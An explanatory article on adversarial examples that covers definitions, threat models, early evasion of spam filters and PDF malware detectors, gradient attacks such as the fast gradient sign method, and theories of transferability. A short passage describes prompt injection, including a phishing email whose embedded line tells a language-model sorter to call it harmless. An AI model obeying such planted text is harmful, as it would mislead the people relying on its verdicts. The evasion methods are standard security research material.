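# Adversarial examples and AI-generated attacks on AI-based defences

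## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, even though the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Researchers then added a pattern to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reproduces both pictures. The name comes from Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who studied the effect in image networks in 2013, but spammers were already disguising messages to get them past learned filters. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion.

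*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by changing an existing input. Most of the technical literature uses the term more narrowly, for an existing input with a change (the perturbation) that causes a mistake but does not alter the input's true class.

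### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers, the vector x. For a greyscale image of h by w pixels, the list has h × w entries, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three times as many. In a neural network, the numbers pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a set of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and constants, called the model's parameters.

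The series ends with one raw score for each class, called a logit. The logits are written Z(x) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, if a network with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, here cat. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so an attacker who wants a different answer has to make another class's logit higher than the cat's.

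The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that label. The loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, for the label "cat" and −ln 0.090, or about 2.41, for "fox".

Training lowers the loss using its gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes by working from the loss back through the layers, and the training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and continue backpropagation to the input, which gives one slope per pixel. If a pixel's slope is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Changing all the pixels slightly in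 the directions that raise the loss makes the correct class less probable, and another class may overtake it. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this as "undoing training". An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss computed for that answer's label.

Most attacks use this input gradient in some form. Attackers who cannot see inside the model often estimate it by sending in slightly different inputs and measuring how the model's scores change.

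### The formal definition

Write C*(x) for the correct class of x, D for some measure of distance and ε for a small limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ C*(x).

An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do. A targeted attack chooses a particular wrong class t in advance and requires C(x′) = t. The distance limit assumes that a small enough change to the input does not change its correct class, so x and x′ have the same one. Many papers also require that the model classified x correctly to begin with. Otherwise, an untargeted attack on a model that is right 80% of the time would succeed on a fifth of the inputs without changing them.

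A targeted attack must cause a specific error, while an untargeted attack can cause any error. Someone who wants to evade a face-recognition system only needs it to mistake them for anybody else, but someone who wants to enter as a particular employee needs it to identify them as that employee. Carlini and Wagner point out that a targeted method can also produce untargeted examples if the attacker runs it against every wrong class and keeps the result closest to the original. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples*. For example, a malware detector may label files only as "malicious" or "benign", and an attacker normally wants a malicious file to pass as benign.

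The definition allows two kinds of search. The first fixes ε and looks for the change within that limit that raises the loss most. The second looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a wrong class. Robustness can be measured as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit or as the shortest distance to an error, averaged over many inputs. Both measures depend on the best possible attack, which usually can't be computed exactly. A successful attack therefore puts an upper limit on the model's robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

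Most papers use one of three distances for D. All three are Lp norms, which combine the changes to the individual coordinates into one number.

- L0 is the number of coordinates that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any coordinate.

If a four-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9), two pixels differ, so L0 = 2. The changes are 0.1 and −0.1, so L2 = √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. The largest change to any pixel is 0.1, so L-infinity = 0.1.

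On larger images, the three measures can rank the same changes quite differently. The table compares that example with two changes to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits on which researchers often test attacks. A common limit for L-infinity is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
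| Four-pixel example | 2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| One pixel of 784 goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels shift by 8/255 | 784 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

None of these distances matches human perception of how similar two images are. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. A person hardly notices, yet for most images the change is large under any Lp norm. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and use the three distances because earlier attacks and defences did.

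### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust, or that an attack works, can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues break down into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A researcher who tests an image network might assume an attacker who wants any wrong class, has a full copy of the network and can change each pixel by at most 8/255. A malware author wants the file to be classified as benign, may be able to submit files and see the verdicts, and can change any part of the program as long as it still works.

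Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Some systems return a probability for every class and others only a final label, and the defender may cap the number of queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a grey-box range in between, where the attacker may, for example, know the network's architecture but not its weights.

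Much research assumes that attackers have white-box access, although outsiders seldom have it to commercial products. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, except for a key that the owner can replace. A defence that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but the reverse is not true. Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker without access can train a substitute model on the target's answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the target.

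Whether an attack breaks a defence also depends on the threat model. If the defence's designers claimed robustness to changes of L2 size up to 1.5, an attack that stays small in L-infinity but exceeds 1.5 in L2 may be informative, but it does not refute their claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against comparing attack success rates (the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal) across different threat models or objectives. A 90% success rate for white-box, untargeted attacks on images is almost no help in predicting how often a black-box attack on an email filter will succeed.

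### Noise, unfamiliar data, poisoning and prompt injection

Random noise can also make a classifier err, but it must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation. Close to the input, the border between two classes is nearly flat, and the adversarial perturbation points straight at it. In a space of d dimensions, on average only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length lies in that direction, so the noise must be roughly √d times as long to cross the border. That factor is 28 for a 28 by 28 greyscale image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this relation for linear classifiers, up to constants and with high probability, and extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose borders do not curve too sharply.

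A model can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see. Testing with random inputs is unlikely to reveal this weakness. Carlini and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, while an adversary who searches for it may find it immediately.

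Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, data come from a different time, place or set of conditions from the training data. One example is a stop sign that the wind has blown over. The model may well get it wrong, but nobody designed the input to cause the error.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the model itself by tampering with its training data or training process. An adversarial example leaves the model untouched and exploits errors it already makes. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor poisoning requires access to both the training data and the model's input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

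Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. The attacker places text in that material, such as a web page or an email, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attack doesn't have to start from an original input or stay within a distance limit, and success often means that the model carries out an order rather than picks a wrong class. A prompt injection can also be part of an adversarial example. Suppose a language model sorts email, and a phishing message contains a line telling it to report the message as harmless. That line is a prompt injection, and the message is an input altered to get a wrong verdict.

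Attacks on language models are generally harder to score. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast them with attacks on image classifiers, where the limit on the attacker is explicit and anyone can count the errors. Researchers who try to make a chatbot produce harmful text almost always allow any input, and they often use a second language model to judge whether the output is harmful. That second model also makes mistakes, and an attacker can sometimes fool it.

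### Does the change have to be invisible?

For images, the distance limit keeps the true class unchanged, a purpose that is easy to confuse with stealth. The true class is what a person sees in the picture. If an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, the classifier would correctly answer "dog". With a small limit, nobody has to inspect each picture to check that it still shows a cat.

A real attacker may not need to escape human notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. They did find attackers with looser constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past an automated copyright filter, but he can crop the picture or put a wide border around it, because his viewers are willing participants who only want to see the fight. A spammer has no original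 message to stay close to, so he can write anything that still delivers the advertisement.

Malware is like spam in that no one will compare it by eye with an earlier version, but the program must still run and do its harm. Gilmer and colleagues think it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a given file, since some already write viruses that encrypt their own contents differently in each copy. For malware, the formal definition therefore replaces the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε with the condition that x′ still does what x did. The attacker can make changes of any size, though careless ones break the program.

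Researchers disagree about how much the image research can tell a defender. Gilmer and colleagues dismiss much of the work on defences against small perturbations as toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. Carlini and colleagues agree that the Lp setting is highly limited but defend it as a minimum test, since a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. This argument is persuasive for images, where an attacker can set each pixel freely. It is weaker for programs and network traffic, because a small change to the numbers that a detector reads may not correspond to any file or connection that could exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers, one of them covering phishing, in which methods designed for continuous data such as images had this problem.

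## How were adversarial examples first demonstrated?

Researchers published the first systematic attacks on learned spam filters in 2004 and 2005, almost ten years before the term "adversarial example" existed. Spammers at the time padded their messages with words common in ordinary mail and broke up suspicious words with punctuation.

### Spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called this the "minimum cost camouflage".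 If every added word has the same cost, the spammer adds the words with the lowest scores first and stops when the message passes.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When he could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. They then built a filter that considers which original messages a spammer might have altered to produce the one it receives. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when he used synonyms. However, they assumed that the spammer knew the original filter completely, that the filter's designer knew the spammer's costs, and that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed.

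Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a black-box attack in which a spammer can't see inside the filter and can only send messages to a test account and check which ones arrive. He starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and lists every difference between it and the spam he wants to send. He then removes differences one at a time, or replaces two with one, and keeps each step only if the filter still accepts the message. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter that checks only whether each word is present, this method makes at most twice as many changes to the spam as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

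The method did better than that in tests on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In over half the runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. The spammer had to send many test messages, though, with a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list. These figures leave out the runs in which the search could not start, which were 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other.

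In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages needed 30 words. Without test messages, he needed up to 150 and had to choose words that were common in a suitable collection of ordinary English but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

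### Malicious PDF files

The spam filters in these studies were linear, so a given word always shifts the total score by the same amount, whatever else the message contains. The attacker can therefore rank the words once and work down the list. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker has to recalculate the best direction as the input changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to do this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

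Their method applies to any classifier that computes a smooth score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x, the attacker solves

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ dmax,

where d is a distance and dmax is the most that the attacker may change. The program takes small steps in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step goes beyond the limit, the program moves back to the edge of the permitted region. It doesn't stop as soon as g falls below zero, because a defender could catch an input that had only just passed by moving the threshold slightly.

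Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on images of handwritten digits. They altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7", although it looked only faintly like a 7. They then attacked detectors that classify PDF files by counting certain structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they only let the attack increase the counts. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training.

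With the detectors set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well. To simulate this attacker, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files, labelled with the real detector's verdicts, and used the substitute's gradient to guide the attack. The attack changed keyword counts rather than actual files, but they considered it straightforward to produce a real file with those counts.

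Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because the search for attacks was weak. Far from the border between the classes, the networks' score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and many more attacks succeeded.

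### Were Szegedy and colleagues the first?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013) that hardly visible changes to photographs could make a leading image-recognition network give almost any answer. Many later papers treat this work as the start of the field.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call that starting date a misconception. They describe the disguised spam of 2004 and 2005 as "the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers", and note that researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints even earlier. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, also dates the field to Dalvi and colleagues, and criticises recent work on deep networks for apparently overlooking theirs. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits the PDF study with the first evasion attack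 based on optimisation. That claim is too broad, since Dalvi and colleagues had already computed their camouflage by solving an optimisation problem, but it may well be true of gradient-based attacks.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, regards the work of Biggio's group and Szegedy's as concurrent. He acknowledges that the PDF study came out earlier in 2013, but his first written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. He says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. In his account, most researchers did not find errors on slightly altered images interesting before about 2013, because image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes. Such errors became surprising only when networks began to match people on some benchmarks.

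Both sides have a stake in the question, since Biggio and Roli worked on the PDF study and Goodfellow is one of Szegedy's co-authors. Going by publication dates, other researchers had evaded learned classifiers, and had used a classifier's gradient to do so, before Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that highly accurate deep networks fail on altered images that look unchanged to a person.

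### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues began with an image x and a wrong label l of their choice. They looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the network gives x + r the label l, and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 distance, and the limits on the pixels keep x + r a valid image. This is a targeted version of the problem that Dalvi and colleagues had posed for spam, with distance in place of the spammer's costs.

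The problem is hard to solve directly because the label changes abruptly. An image is either an "ostrich" to the network or it isn't, so the label gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss, unlike the label, changes smoothly with the pixels. The constant c sets how heavily distance is weighted. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so chooses better steps. They used the box-constrained version, which keeps each pixel within its range.

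The result depends on c. Suppose that an image has a single adjustable number r, and that the network assigns label l the probability 1/(1 + e^(1−10r)), so that the label changes when r passes 0.1. The program then minimises cr + ln(1 + e^(1−10r)). With c = 1, the solution is r = 0.32, which changes the label but goes much further than necessary. With c = 4, it is 0.14, which is closer to the border. With c = 6, the penalty on distance is so large that the solution is 0.06, and the label stays the same. A value of c just under 5 changes the label with the smallest r.

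In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c allows a larger change. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still produces the label l, although they write that they searched for the minimum c.

If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this method would find the smallest change that works. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search can settle on a larger change than necessary, and the distances they measured are upper limits on the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner later got better results by replacing the loss with a different function.

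### Ostriches and digits

One of the targets was AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their published examples as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. In their experiments on digits, they define distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. If they used the same definition and scale here, the typical change was less than two of the 256 brightness steps.

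They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They had trained a car detector on top of it, and small changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars. In every network they studied, they found an adversarial example close to the original for every image they tried.

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The researchers measured the average distortion needed to make each model misclassify every training image. It ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 1.6 to 3.9 in L2 distance. The most resistant model was a linear classifier trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, but it also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits. Two networks, each with two hidden layers, misclassified less than 2% of the test digits, but average distortions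 of 0.058 and 0.065 were enough to make them misclassify every training image.

Random noise had far less effect. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, to a sample of digits. A person could hardly read them, yet 51% still got the right label, while none of the adversarial digits did, with a distortion of only about 0.06. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, still larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors on the training digits in either of the two networks with hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

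They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The improvement appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the input images. These are error rates on ordinary digits, and the researchers did not report whether the new network was harder to attack.

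### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial examples made for each model to the others, to test whether the examples merely exploited some accident of one network's training and would therefore be harmless to any other. Two of the networks had two hidden layers. Examples made for one of these caused an error rate of 20.3% in the other, while examples made for the second caused only 6.6% in the first. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered training digits, so the changes must have caused all of these errors.

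The results for linear models are harder to interpret. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight penalty misclassified 21.1% of one set of adversarial examples, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

All these models had learned from the same images, so for a stricter test the researchers split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three new networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had hidden layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The researchers then made adversarial versions of the test digits for each network, and also amplified the changes to a distortion of 0.1.

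| Altered digits | Network tested | Errors at a distortion of about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | B (same half, other layer sizes) | 26.2% | 98% |
| Made for A | C (other half, same layer sizes) | 5.9% | 43% |
| Made for B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| Made for B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| Made for C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| Made for C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

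At the smaller distortion, changing the training images removed most of the effect, leaving an error rate of 5.9%, only about four percentage points above the network's normal rate. This is expected because the search looks for the smallest change that fools A and so stops just past A's border. If C's border lies slightly further out, C still gets the digit right. A larger step in the same direction often crosses C's border too, while noise of equal size rarely does. The two networks must therefore share some directions in which they are vulnerable.

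Transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples to fool models other than the one they were made for. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing it. The earlier PDF attack had relied on something similar, but its substitute detector was the same type of classifier as the target and had learned from the target's classifications. Szegedy and colleagues found the effect between networks trained on separate data. However, their measurements come from small networks and simple digits, and they had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, the type normally used for images.

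### How much can a layer magnify a change?

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how far a small change could grow as it passes through a network. If φk(x) is the output of layer k for the input x, the layer's Lipschitz bound is a number Lk such that

‖φk(x) − φk(x + r)‖ ≤ Lk‖r‖ for every x and r.

A layer with a bound of 3 can at most triple the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network.

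In a typical layer of AlexNet, the nonlinear function sets negative results to zero, which can't move two outputs further apart, and the layer's constants cancel out in the difference between the outputs. Only the table of weights can magnify that difference, by at most its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which multiplying by the table can lengthen any vector. A table that triples changes in one direction and halves them in every other direction therefore has a bound of 3, although it shrinks most changes.

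For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, the bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Their product is about 790,000, ignoring the layers in between that rescale the signals. In principle, a tiny change to the image could have an enormous effect on the output, but it would grow that much only if it pointed in the most sensitive direction at every layer, and there may be no image for which this happens. Szegedy and colleagues caution that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist.

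Small bounds, however, can rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than any other. The output has to move by at least √2, or about 1.41, to close this gap. If the whole network had a bound of 1, no change to the image with an L2 size below 1.41 could alter the answer. With a bound of 790,000, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.000002, so it is useless in practice. Szegedy and colleagues therefore proposed penalising large bounds during training. They noted that their analysis did not attempt to explain why the same adversarial examples fool networks trained on different data.

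## Why do adversarial examples exist, and why do they fool more than one model?

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. A good explanation has to cover both why a tiny change can reverse the decision of an accurate model and why the same change often fools another model trained on different data. The main proposed causes are the shape of the function a network learns, the data it learns from, the number of dimensions, and the way a network stores information.

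### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may lie in pockets distributed like the rational numbers, or fractions. There is a fraction between any two points on the number line, yet a number picked at random is almost certainly not a fraction. Adversarial examples might likewise be so improbable that they hardly ever turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it. This would explain how a network can do well on a test and badly under attack.

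Other researchers speculated that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are so nonlinear that their decisions change erratically from point to point. The measurements on digits were already evidence against this. One purely linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the two networks with hidden layers, even though a linear function cannot change erratically.

Transferability is also hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in pockets that arise by accident in one network's irregular function, because another network should have its pockets elsewhere. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also moved an image of a digit step by step in an adversarial direction and found that the network kept misclassifying it over a wide range of step sizes.

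### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear model computes the score w·x, the sum of all the pixels, each multiplied by its weight. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score changes by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε, so the best perturbation is η = ε sign(w). It raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

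Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, each weight has size 0.1 and each pixel changes by 0.05. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. In a two-class model that converts the score into a probability, a shift of 3.92 can reduce the model's confidence from 98% to 50%, while a shift of 0.14 would reduce it by less than half a percentage point. With more pixels, the effect on the score grows even though no pixel changes by more than 0.05.

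A neural network has no single list of weights, but close to the input x its loss J is roughly linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the input gradient. The argument for the linear model now applies with the gradient in place of the weights, and gives

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one pass of backpropagation, while the L-BFGS search needs many. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.007 to make a model classify the panda as a gibbon.

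In a test on MNIST digits, ε was 0.25, which changed the images visibly but left the digits easy to read. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An attack that treats the network as linear would not work so well if the network were strongly nonlinear near its inputs. Designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train.

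For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers had little success training deeper versions. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks hardly helped, since an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of the digits.

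The linear account explains transfer by the direction of the perturbation. Any sufficiently large change that points roughly along a model's gradient will raise its loss, so two models with similar gradients share many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

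Later results weakened the claim that linearity is the main cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the loss departs from its linear approximation at some adversarial examples, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The linear argument also takes the weights as given. It explains why many small changes to the input add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

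### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the weights are easy to exploit because they pick up real patterns in the data. In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

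where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ for every input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

A made-up example with two independent features shows why a classifier would rely on a feature that a small change can reverse. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so it gives the right class 84% of the time. Feature B averages only +0.05 and −0.05, but its standard deviation is 0.02, so it is right 99% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 125 for B. An attacker who shifts A by 0.1 changes the score by only 0.1, but the same shift in B changes it by 12.5, enough to make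 the classifier assign a typical member of one class to the other.

To test whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine classes. The experiment had four steps.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
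2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and made a small perturbation that led the network to give that class.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The second network did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11% with nine equally common classes. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing from them about real cats.

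| Training data | Correct on clean CIFAR-10 images | Correct on clean images from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the more demanding test. Every dog, for instance, is given the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would misclassify real dogs. The accuracy of 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation happened to strengthen, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper.

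The same account explains transfer. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that changes those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with the network ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the types that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

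They also tried to remove the fragile features. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they made a new picture that produced nearly the same internal signals in a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5. The same training on the original photographs gave 95.3% and 0%. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained fragile features.

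### Are some adversarial examples just bugs?

The experiments show that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, but do not show that all of them do. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between models, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common "adversarial bugs" are, meaning altered images that exploit a weakness of one particular set of weights. They attacked one network and showed the original and altered images to four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the four networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between real images of the two classes, the researchers concluded that the attack had changed features of the data. If the outputs hardly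 changed, they classified the altered image as a bug.

After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Examples made specifically not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. A sizeable share of successful examples were bugs when the attack could make only very small changes, but most exploited features when it could make larger ones. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

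Their measure uses transfer to detect shared features, so it cannot prove that shared features cause transfer. The training experiments provide evidence for that, because a new network learns something about clean images from transferable perturbations but not from non-transferable ones.

Researchers also dispute how broadly useful non-robust features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a 2023 objection that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised learning, where every training example has a label. The paper also identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attack.

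### Too many dimensions or too little data?

In 2018, Justin Gilmer, Ali Shafahi and their respective co-authors published mathematical results showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain kinds of data. For such data, any classifier's decision boundary will pass close to a large share of the inputs.

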